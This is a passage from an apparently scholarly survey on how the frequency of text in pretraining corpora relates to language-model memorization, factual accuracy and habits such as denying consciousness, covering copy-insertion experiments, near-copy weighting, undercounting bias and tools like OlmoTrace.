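The comparison between model families cannot confirm this because of two problems, which Nik Khah together calls a pincer. First, the comparison needs sentences that are common in one corpus and rare in the other, but every famous line is common in both. A line with thousands of copies also has misquotations, parodies and commentary, all of which could make it easier to predict, so the counts cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. Second, below a thousand copies, the two corpora differ enough for a fair comparison, but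 the trace is very faint.

The position of the boundary is uncertain. Only twelve lines provide evidence above a thousand copies, and they differ from the ordinary sentences in other ways besides their counts. No model tested has more than 13 billion parameters, and the larger pair ran with weights rounded to 8 bits to fit on the graphics card. This rounding adds noise, which could hide a stronger trace in those models.

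One result suggests that this difficulty may ease for larger models. When Nik Khah pooled all the pairs of originals and edits, the gap rose with the number of copies at 13B, with a rank correlation of 0.21, but not at 1B or 7B. All three models processed the same sentences, so fame alone does not explain why only the largest shows the trend. However, the trend depends mainly on the same twelve lines.

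### Inserting texts a known number of times

An experimenter can remove the link between a text's fame and its number of copies by choosing that number at random. For their *Hubble* models, Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. They then randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies and placed every copy, uncut, between two ordinary documents. The copies made up only 0.08 per cent of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016 per cent of the 500-billion-token one.

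The texts with no copies serve as non-members of the same kind. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the loss test gave these AUC scores:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

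Because copy counts were assigned at random, texts with 64 copies were not systematically easier or better known than texts with none, so the copies themselves must have lowered the loss. Counting how often existing text occurs cannot establish this. The experiment also tested popularity separately by comparing passages from frequently and rarely downloaded books. With the same number of copies, the 1B model memorised both about equally well, and the 8B models memorised passages from the popular books only slightly better. These were ordinary passages, so the result is weaker evidence about famous lines.

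The table can be reconciled with Nik Khah's scores, which stay flat up to 999 copies, because the corpora, models and texts differ. In 500 billion tokens, 16 copies are as frequent as 128 in the 4 trillion tokens on which OLMo 2 1B trained, and 64 are as frequent as 512. The *Hubble* model is also eight times as large, and its texts include whole passages and biographies, which give a test more tokens than one sentence does. The number of copies at which a trace appears therefore depends on the model, the corpus size and the kind of text.

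When the copies appear in training also affects how much the model memorizes, but a corpus index gives the same count regardless of timing. In the smaller models, text inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable memory at the end. Text inserted only during the last quarter left more memory than the same number of copies spread over the whole run.

The apparent threshold also depended on the measurement. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages showed a significant difference in loss at 4 copies, but in verbatim extraction only at 16.

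For a single exposure, the most careful measurements come from Hayes and colleagues, who trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their test compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the available data. About half of these reference models trained on the text, so comparing them with the rest shows how much training on it changes the loss. Even so, the test's AUC for detecting whether a model had trained on a text stayed below 0.7 for models of every size after one pass over the usual amount of data. When a small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

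### The same copies under different training

How memorization increases with the number of copies depends on the training method. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) inserted book excerpts between 1 and 128 times into the data for two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens. One model learned to predict text from left to right, while the other, which had the same architecture, also learned to fill gaps. This method, common for code models, moves a stretch of text to the end and trains the model to predict it from what came before and after.

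The researchers gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and calculated its probability of generating the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. As the number of copies increased, extraction from the ordinary model rose quickly and then levelled off, as in the 2022 study. Extraction from the gap-filling model rose roughly in a straight line. It was lower than in the ordinary model when there were few copies, but higher at 128. In total, 3,279 passages were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the gap-filling model.

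The gap was in a different place each time an excerpt was repeated, so the gap-filling model was trained to fill in different parts. von Arx and Dieudonné also found that passages at the start of an excerpt were easier to extract than those at random positions. Testing only openings would therefore show a stronger effect of copies.

An experiment at OpenAI is a reason for caution about studies that mix many copy numbers in one training run. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on emails that ended in made-up four-digit codes. They ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model gave it. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on a mix of codes with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies, even the codes with two copies ranked well above chance, but this signal disappeared when every code had two copies.

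The frequently repeated codes had apparently helped the model learn the rare ones, perhaps by teaching it the format. The *Hubble* models were also trained on texts with different numbers of copies. Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training models on one category of text at a time, but each category still included the full range of copy numbers, so the check does not rule out this effect. The effect seems most likely for the biographies, since many follow one template. It may be much smaller in *Hubble* than it was with the emails, because the *Hubble* texts are more varied and make up a tiny part of the data.

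Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied whether the email the model had to rewrite already showed the code. If it did, the model could copy the code, and later failed to recall it without that help even after many repetitions. If the code was hidden, the model had to produce it from the surrounding details, and recall could become reliable. Something similar may happen in pretraining when one page repeats a phone number twenty times. The model can copy the later occurrences from the first, so the page may add less to its memory than twenty separate pages would.

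### Near-copies as fractions of a copy

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much each near-copy adds to a model's memory of a text. They wrote passages of 100 tokens, trained existing models further on altered versions, and tested how well loss-based methods recognised the originals. They then found how many exact copies produced the same AUC. If ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counted as 0.6 of an exact copy.

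| Change to each copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens come from four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The other rows come from one of these models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, with paraphrases written by three language models.

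Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 15 tokens with random ones, often destroying the sense, a copy was still worth 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases were also worth more when they kept more of the original word sequences. Searching for small edits is therefore more useful for estimating verbatim memory than searching for similar meanings. Facts may behave differently, since in the *Hubble* experiments an 8B model trained on many paraphrases of biographies recalled personal details from a name alone better than one trained on identical copies.

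These fractions make it possible to estimate an effective number of copies. If a text has *c* exact copies and *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on near-copies of different kinds, worth *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and so on, the estimate is

effective copies = *c* + *ρ*₁*n*₁ + *ρ*₂*n*₂ + …

Shilov and colleagues searched for near-copies in SlimPajama, a version of RedPajama with near-identical documents removed. They took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5 per cent of the corpus and scaled up the results. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further copies with at most 14 edits, each of which adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Another 20,000 had up to 50 edits, and those with the most edits add about 0.2 times as much.

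The close near-copies bring the effective number to 1,000 + 0.6 × 4,000 = 3,400. Counting the distant ones at 0.2 adds 4,000, for a total of 7,400. The exact count would then be too low by a factor of three to seven. This estimate is rough because it assumes that thousands of fractions simply add up. It also applies to heavily copied text, much of which follows templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ only in names and numbers.

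Near-copies also complicate Nik Khah's result. Two sentences may each have five exact copies, but one may also have fifty near-copies with different line breaks or quotation marks. The study treats their exposures as equal even though they differ. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between exposure and loss could be stronger than −0.08.

### Simple strings and texts processed once

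Some strings need fewer copies than others before a model memorizes them. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured a string's complexity by compressing it with a standard program and dividing the compressed length by the original length. A row of identical characters scores close to 0, and text without repetition scores much higher. They gave Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, another open model, 32 tokens of context and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens each model generated next into the real continuation.

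Recall improved with more copies, and simpler strings needed fewer copies to reach the same level. Two strings with equal counts can therefore leave very different traces in the model. A researcher comparing them should at least compress both to estimate their complexity.

Duan and colleagues then used versions of the models saved at intervals during training to follow complex sequences that the models had processed only once. Some stayed in memory long afterwards. The number of errors on a given sequence rose and fell from one saved version to the next, and a text that seemed forgotten could return without another exposure. Adding random noise to the model's weights sometimes brought one back too. Testing only the final model can therefore miss such texts.

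This could still be consistent with the *Hubble* result that text from the first quarter of training was forgotten. Only a small minority of the sequences stayed memorized, and *Hubble*'s averages over many inserted texts could hide a few exceptions.

The model may also have seen some of these texts more than once. Duan and colleagues counted a sequence as repeated only if another document shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, which misses many near-copies. One of their examples is an automatic reply in Spanish from a chat bot for users of the Ubuntu operating system. A later version of the model added an instruction to the reply to type a "join" command, possibly because it had learned from other versions of the message. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models throughout training, also notes that apparent memories of a single exposure are often reconstructions of text that follows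 a template. To show that one exposure was enough, a researcher would have to search for shorter and inexact matches too, or write a new text and insert it into the training data once.

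## Term frequency and what a model knows

Because a fact can be worded in many ways, researchers cannot count its occurrences as they count copies of a passage. A model can learn Dante's birthplace, for example, from a biography, a travel guide and a quiz that have no sentence in common. Researchers instead count names, numbers or pairs of names, and compare the counts with the share of questions a model answers correctly. Models nearly always do better on more common terms, but that alone does not show that the extra mentions are the reason.

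### Arithmetic and trivia

A model that has learned how to multiply should do equally well on common and rare numbers. In an early test of this, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counted how often whole numbers of up to six digits occur in the Pile. It tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, on questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" after two solved examples. The first number was always below 100 and the second at most 50. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth, although average accuracy was only 35.9 per cent. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points and average accuracy was 88.2 per cent.

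Even the rare numbers in this test occurred millions of times, so the model had seen each of them often. Common numbers may be easier to work with, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are frequent in text and easy to multiply by. The study's results for unit conversion fit this explanation. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and after 16 examples the model got every answer right regardless of frequency. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim.

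Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, extended the comparison to facts. They processed several corpora with an entity linker, a program that finds mentions of people, places and things and matches each to a database entry. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its main entity and the answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten points for every tenfold increase.

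### Counting a fact through two names

The count of "Dante" is a poor measure of how often a corpus gives his birthplace, because many pages about him discuss only the *Divine Comedy*. The count of "Florence" is worse. A page with both names is more likely to say that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues compared the three kinds of count and found that all of them correlated with accuracy. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

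Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar pattern inside models. They studied two dozen relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they tested whether one linear formula,

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

converts the model's internal representation of any subject, *s*, into its representation of the answer, *o*. To score a formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The score is the share of edits that worked. Across relations and stages of training in the OLMo models, it had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its answer occur together. The correlation was 0.66 with the count of the subject and 0.59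 with the count of the answer.

In the two larger models, relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs co-occurred 1,000 to 2,000 times. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about 4,000 co-occurrences. The threshold was the same early and late in training, so longer training does not explain it. But a model can also answer correctly without a good linear formula. Stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named the constellation correctly in 84 per cent of cases, while the formula worked in 44 per cent.

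Researchers can also use these measurements to roughly estimate counts in a corpus that only its developer can search. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to predict counts from OLMo's scores and applied it to GPT-J. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count in the Pile for 65 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average. Individual predictions can be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the program estimated 5,826 when it worked from Prince William and 131 when it worked from Prince Harry.

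A co-occurrence count can be higher or lower than the number of times a text states a fact, so it is not a lower bound on that number. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. The count also misses statements that use a pronoun or an unrecognised name.

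A narrower window excludes more accidental pairs. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only if both names are in the same sentence, after reducing words to their base forms so that more variants match. *LMEnt* (2025) uses annotated mentions of entities instead of strings, which gives more accurate estimates of how often a fact occurs. Even with these estimates, frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot.

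### Predicting single answers

A trend averaged over thousands of questions may not help much in judging a single answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether counts can identify hallucinations, defined here as wrong answers. They built a suffix array over RedPajama and averaged the counts of the short token sequences in each question. On two sets of trivia questions, this average distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor.

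Combining the counts with the answer's probability in a small decision tree raised accuracy at spotting wrong answers from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 58.8 to 72.7 per cent on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain is uncertain because a plain cut-off on the answer's probability already reached 64.2 per cent, and results varied widely between repeats. The combined version also included the question's probability, so the counts may account for only part of the improvement.

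Averaging the counts of the terms in a question is also a crude way to measure exposure to a fact. One TriviaQA question gives the publication date of the *Communist Manifesto* and asks who wrote it. "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens, occurs 1.6 million times in RedPajama, while "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times, so the average mostly reflects the count for "Manifesto". Zhang and colleagues also found that very common answers were often wrong, which they attribute to memorised or formulaic phrases.

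Jia and colleagues went further and had counts answer the questions without a language model choosing between the options. For their medical exam questions, each diagnosis *d* gets a score from its *k* symptoms *x*₁ to *x*ₖ:

score(*d*) = Σ ln(*C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) + 0.001) − (*k* − 1) · ln(*C*(*d*) + 0.001).

*C*(*d*) is the count of the diagnosis, and *C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) is the number of times it occurs near symptom *x*ᵢ. A diagnosis scores higher if a large share of its mentions are near each symptom, and also if it is common overall. In RedPajama, "double vision" occurs near "multiple sclerosis" 10,611 times and near "myasthenia gravis" 5,363 times. But multiple sclerosis has about 1.6 million mentions and myasthenia gravis about 172,000, so the shares are 0.7 and 3.1 per cent. With the other symptoms included, the formula gives the correct diagnosis, myasthenia gravis.

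| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| Counts from Dolma | 46.7% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 44.1% |
| Counts from RedPajama | 44.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 47.0% |

Neither model's accuracy differed significantly from that of the counts paired with it, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the models answer by anything like this formula. OLMo and the Dolma counts were both right on 24.8 per cent of questions, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected from two unrelated methods with the same accuracies. If OLMo relied mainly on these co-occurrences, the overlap should be much larger. The result is more useful as a warning about the exam, since a method with no medical reasoning can match a language model on it.

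### Common and rare entities

Other studies compare the two ends of the frequency range. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) built an infini-gram index of Olmo 3's training data, with 7.4 trillion tokens from pretraining and two later stages. The index takes up about 50 terabytes. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five kinds, including people, places and products, and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. They then asked two Olmo 3 models which entity in a pair was more popular and turned the answers into rankings.

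The 32B model's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the corpus counts. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.755 with the same counts. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training text shapes the models' judgments more than real-world popularity does.

Keeping only the extremes makes both correlations look stronger than they are. Suppose a ranking puts all 200 common entities above all 200 rare ones but orders each group at random. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the variance of all the ranks is 1/12. The group averages are ¼ and ¾, and their variance is 1/16. The rank correlation is therefore

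(1/16) ÷ (1/12) = 0.75.

The correlations within each group are more informative. The 32B model's rankings correlated with the corpus counts at 0.31 among rare entities and 0.51 among common ones, while page views correlated with the counts at 0.10 and 0.41. The models' rankings therefore follow the counts to some extent, even among rare names. However, the published results omit the correlation between the models' rankings and page views, so a reader cannot tell whether the models follow the counts or page views more closely.

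Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, compared common and rare names using four-option factual questions. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for exact names and had another language model write the questions from the text. Each rare name occurred exactly once.

| OLMo 2 Instruct | Common names | Names found once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
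| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

The accuracy for rare names is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it does not show how much a model learns from a single mention. This is because a name with one exact match may also appear in other spellings, and a model can rule out implausible options without having been trained on the source. Testing a similar model trained without those documents would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

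Ye and colleagues also asked the models about news events from after March 2025, which OLMo 2's training data could not contain. The 32B model answered about 44 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 80 to 83 per cent of questions based on its training data. But Ye and colleagues had first removed every news question that any of the three models answered correctly, even once in 11 attempts, without being shown answer options. This filter tends to lower the news scores. A gap remained without it, although its size varied.

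### Predicting the next word

Frequency also helps predict how models continue ordinary sentences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used infini-gram to calculate how likely each word is after the one to four words before it. They compared these probabilities, along with each word's overall frequency, with the probabilities from 1,418 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The sentences they used were not in the training data.

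Early in training, the models' predictions most closely matched plain word frequency. They then best matched two-word sequences, then three-word sequences and eventually five-word ones, while the match with shorter sequences weakened. Word frequency, five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities at the peak, depending on the model. After the earliest steps, these three measures always explained at least half.

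The results barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues replaced the counts from a model's own corpus with counts from another English corpus. Much of the match therefore reflects which words usually follow one another in English, information that any large sample of English provides. The match does not show that a prediction comes from particular passages in the training data.

Facts also seem to rank similarly by frequency in different corpora. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between them. Nik Khah's correlation for sentences from novels was only 0.15. A proxy corpus may be good enough for ranking well-known facts even if it is useless for counting copies of a page. Some of the agreement in Kandpal's rankings could come from the entity linker making the same mistakes in every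 corpus.

### Popularity, ease and related text

A correlation between frequency and accuracy has at least three other possible explanations. Popular things are written about more, but they also have features that help a model guess. Questions about common facts, such as multiplication by 10, may be easier to answer. And a frequently mentioned person appears in many related passages, from which a model can infer an answer that no passage states.

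A model can even answer correctly from popularity alone, without knowing the fact. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models which of two countries is larger. In OLMo 2's corpus, a country's mention count correlates with its area at 0.62, both on a logarithmic scale, so a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country will often be right. It would be wrong about France and Brazil, because France is mentioned about three times as often but is much smaller.

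Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the corpus, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it less likely that the rare questions were badly written or unusually complex. But finding an answer on a page differs from recalling it, so the comparison does not fully control for difficulty.

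Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Comparing the same questions in both models controls for popularity and ease, but not for related text, because the deletions removed whole documents, about 30 per cent of the corpus. The experiment also compares all the relevant documents with none, so it does not show how much accuracy would change if their number doubled. Accuracy was already low on questions with few relevant documents, so it could not fall much.

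Chan and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They trained 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with a small number of sentences comparing countries. In some runs, countries had their natural frequencies. In others, the researchers selected text so that each country appeared about equally often. With natural frequencies, the models first tended to choose the more common country, then the one in a particular position in the question, and only later the larger one. With equal frequencies in both kinds of text, the first tendency almost disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

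The countries and questions were the same in every run, so fame and difficulty cannot explain the change. But selecting different text may also have changed the information about each country that the models were trained on. The experiment shows that frequency causes a bias toward common names, not that it improves knowledge of them. With natural frequencies, the bias never fully disappeared, and late in training the models still did better when the larger country was also the one mentioned more often. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, but the researchers could only observe the frequencies in their training data, not change them.

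The *Hubble* experiments deal with all three explanations by randomly assigning how many copies of each biography went into the training data. But repeated copies of one biography are a poor imitation of a fact that thousands of people mention in different words.

### Undercounts that differ between terms

A correlation can be wrong even if every count is a valid lower bound, because a query may match most mentions of one term and few of another. In the invented example below, a researcher searches for one spelling of each of eight names and compares the counts with a model's accuracy.

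| Name | True mentions | Share caught | Count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 30% |
| B | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 40% |
| C | 4,000 | 15% | 600 | 50% |
| D | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 60% |
| E | 4,000 | 20% | 800 | 30% |
| F | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 40% |
| G | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 | 50% |
| H | 4,000 | 80% | 3,200 | 60% |

Among names A to D, accuracy has a perfect positive relationship with true mentions but a perfect negative one with the counts. This could happen if writers refer to the best-known people by surname or nickname, so that a search for the full name misses most mentions of them. Names E to H all have the same number of true mentions, but accuracy rises with the count. Having many spellings could lower both a name's count and the model's accuracy on it. None of the eight counts exceeds the true number of mentions.

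If *T* is the true number of mentions, *s* the share caught and *c* = *sT* the count, then ln *c* = ln *T* + ln *s*. For accuracy *a*, it follows that

cov(ln *c*, *a*) = cov(ln *T*, *a*) + cov(ln *s*, *a*),

where cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. If every query catches the same share of mentions, the last term is zero and the correlation is unaffected. If the shares vary but are unrelated to both accuracy and true frequency, the correlation only gets weaker. When ln *s* varies as much as ln *T*, for example, the correlation shrinks to about 71 per cent of its true size. The direction becomes unreliable when the share caught is related to accuracy, and a larger sample of names does not fix that.

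Excluding names with several meanings causes the same problem. Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. This keeps irrelevant matches out of the count, but it misses more mentions of entities with ambiguous short names than of entities with distinctive ones.

In the diagnosis study, undercounting affected some answers more than others. For one patient with a "throbbing headache", the correct answer was "hypertensive emergency", but the two phrases never occurred together in the corpus. Adding three synonyms for the headache moved that diagnosis from fourth place to first. In another question, adding "high blood pressure" and two other synonyms for "hypertension" made the result worse, because some of the other options gained co-occurrences while the correct answer, "Dejerine syndrome", still had none. Many texts call this condition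 "medial medullary syndrome". The query did not include that name, so even with more synonyms for the symptom, it would miss any co-occurrences in texts that used only that name for the disease.

Chan and colleagues reduce such errors by adding up the counts for all names of a country, including "U.S.A." and "the U.S.". The count for a single name can also be relevant. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted both all mentions of an entity and mentions of the particular name used in a question. In Pythia 12B, both counts correlated with accuracy, the total more strongly. A researcher who can search for only one spelling can sample pages known to be about each entity and measure the share of mentions that the query finds. If that share is much lower for some entities than for others, the counts need correcting before anyone compares them with accuracy.

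## Explaining a behaviour by counting strings

Researchers also use counts to explain a model's habits, such as a chatbot's tendency to deny that it is conscious. They find the habit's typical wording in a corpus and conclude that the model learned it there. A count can show that the wording occurs in the corpus, but it can't alone establish that this text caused the habit.

### Four premises

Suppose a chatbot often writes "I don't have feelings", and a search finds those words thousands of times in its pretraining corpus. To conclude that the chatbot learned the habit from those passages, a researcher needs four premises:

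1. The passages are instances of the behaviour.
2. The model trained on them.
3. Training on them was enough to teach the behaviour.
4. No other text or stage of training explains it better.

Checking the first premise requires reading the matches. The Pile contains "I don't have feelings" 903 times but never contains "as an AI language model". People probably wrote most of those 903 sentences about themselves, often about romance.

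A count is most useful for testing whether a phrase was in the training data. If training used the whole indexed corpus, the count is a lower bound on the model's exposure to the phrase, and a single relevant hit refutes the claim that the phrase was absent. But the count cannot show that the data caused the behaviour, because the model might have produced the phrase anyway.

Counts provide little evidence about the third premise, because the number of passages needed depends on the model, the rest of the data and the timing. A researcher can at least partly check the fourth by counting the same strings in the data for every stage of training and seeing where they are concentrated.

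### Where denials of consciousness come from

Šekrst made this comparison in September 2026. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens in two pretraining corpora and two post-training sets. One post-training set contains example dialogues from the Tülu 3 collection, and OLMo 2 was trained on a variant of it. The other contains the pairs of better and worse answers used for OLMo 2's preference training.

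| String | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I am a language model | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
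| I don't have access | 72.2 | 99.8 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 225.9 | 366.4 | 106 | 165 |

The post-training rates are approximate because Šekrst estimated the size of those sets at four characters per token. Different assumptions would put the first rate for the dialogues between 2,398 and 2,931, still far above 0.28. The last column includes rejected answers, so a high rate there does not mean the training favoured the phrase.

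Šekrst had expected the habit to begin in pretraining. The OLMo 2 base model should have picked up the denial because Dolma contains chatbot transcripts, and Pythia should not have, because the Pile predates them. To test this, Šekrst gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six next words: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data".

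The prediction failed. In 24 saved versions of OLMo 2 1B, spread over 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability of "feelings" never rose above about 0.02 after the first billion tokens. It ended at 0.001, while the probability of "access" ended at 0.96. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the final probabilities were 0.005 for "feelings" and 0.94 for "access".

Šekrst argues that the denial appeared in the pretraining text but too rarely to become the default. The base model completes the sentence as people usually complete "I don't have", and in Dolma "access" follows those words 34 times as often as "feelings". The model also favours "access", but by a much larger ratio of about 740 to 1. The two ratios were unlikely to match exactly, since the counts leave out the first half of the opening.

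The base model could still write as a chatbot. In its sampled texts, 74 per cent of the first-person statements about being an AI came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about an AI. This fits another difference between the corpora, since phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile.

### What changed in post-training

The probability of "feelings" jumped when Ai2 trained the model on example dialogues. Šekrst also asked each version ten plain questions, most of them about consciousness, feelings and similar states, and sorted the answers by keyword:

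| Measure | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Probability of "access" | 0.963 | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.247 |
| Plain question, answer denies | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Plain question, answer affirms | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

The base model's percentages partly reflect how common words like "no" are in ordinary text, so the changes between training stages are more informative than the percentages themselves. The dialogues are full of denials, but training on them barely raised the share of answers that deny. That share rose during preference training, which hardly affected the probability of "feelings". The counts help explain where the vocabulary came from, but not why the assistant usually answers no.

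The denials also depend on formatting, which counting the phrase in the training data would not have revealed. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the released assistant denied in 36.0 per cent of answers and affirmed in 32.4 per cent, close to the base model's rates.

Rates and raw counts can also point to different stages. "I am an AI" occurs about 1,800 times in Dolma, the pretraining data, and 331 times in the dialogues, but its rate is over 700 times as high in the dialogues. The evidence for post-training comes mainly from testing the model before and after each stage. These tests show that the dialogue stage changed the model's vocabulary, but they cannot separate the effect of these phrases from the effect of the rest of the dialogues.

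Another weakness is that the counts come from Dolma 1.7, which, as Šekrst acknowledges, is only a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining data. They therefore cannot show that the denial was sparse in that data. Most of OLMo 2's pretraining data ends in 2022, and ChatGPT became public only on 30 November of that year, so the model may have trained on even fewer chatbot transcripts than the Dolma counts suggest. If so, the flat curve is weaker evidence about whether a base model can learn the habit from transcripts. The public index of OLMo-mix would allow a direct count.

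### A frequency explanation that failed on single sentences

Another of Šekrst's tests shows how an average can mislead. It compared the probability a model assigns to sentences about itself, such as "I feel anxious today", with the probability it assigns to matching sentences about others, such as "You feel anxious today". The base model assigned slightly higher probability to the sentences about itself, but after training on the dialogues, the model assigned higher probability to those about others.

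The corpora seemed to explain the change. On average, first-person wordings were about 4.9 times as common as the others in Dolma, but only 2.2 times as common in the dialogues. If frequency were the cause, the sentence pairs with the largest shift in frequency should also show the largest shift in the model.

Across the seven pairs that Šekrst could check, the correlation was −0.38, although a positive one was expected. For example, "I suffer" became more than ten times rarer relative to "Dogs suffer", but the model's preference moved towards "I suffer". The averages alone would have suggested that string counts explained the behaviour. Seven pairs are too few to rule out a link, and Šekrst draws no conclusion from them.

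### Searching from an output

Šekrst chose the strings in advance. OlmoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for parts of it in the training data, so the user doesn't have to guess which phrases matter. Liu and colleagues, who developed it at Ai2, describe five steps:

1. Starting at each token of the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the training data. It drops runs that cut a word in half, continue past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
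2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the answer.

Because the list is sorted, the program can do the first step without trying every possible length, which would be slow. For example, if the string is again "aabaca" and the answer contains "abcb", then "abcb" would fall between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. "abcb" shares its first two letters with "abaca" but only the first with "aca", so the longest run is "ab", found with a single lookup.

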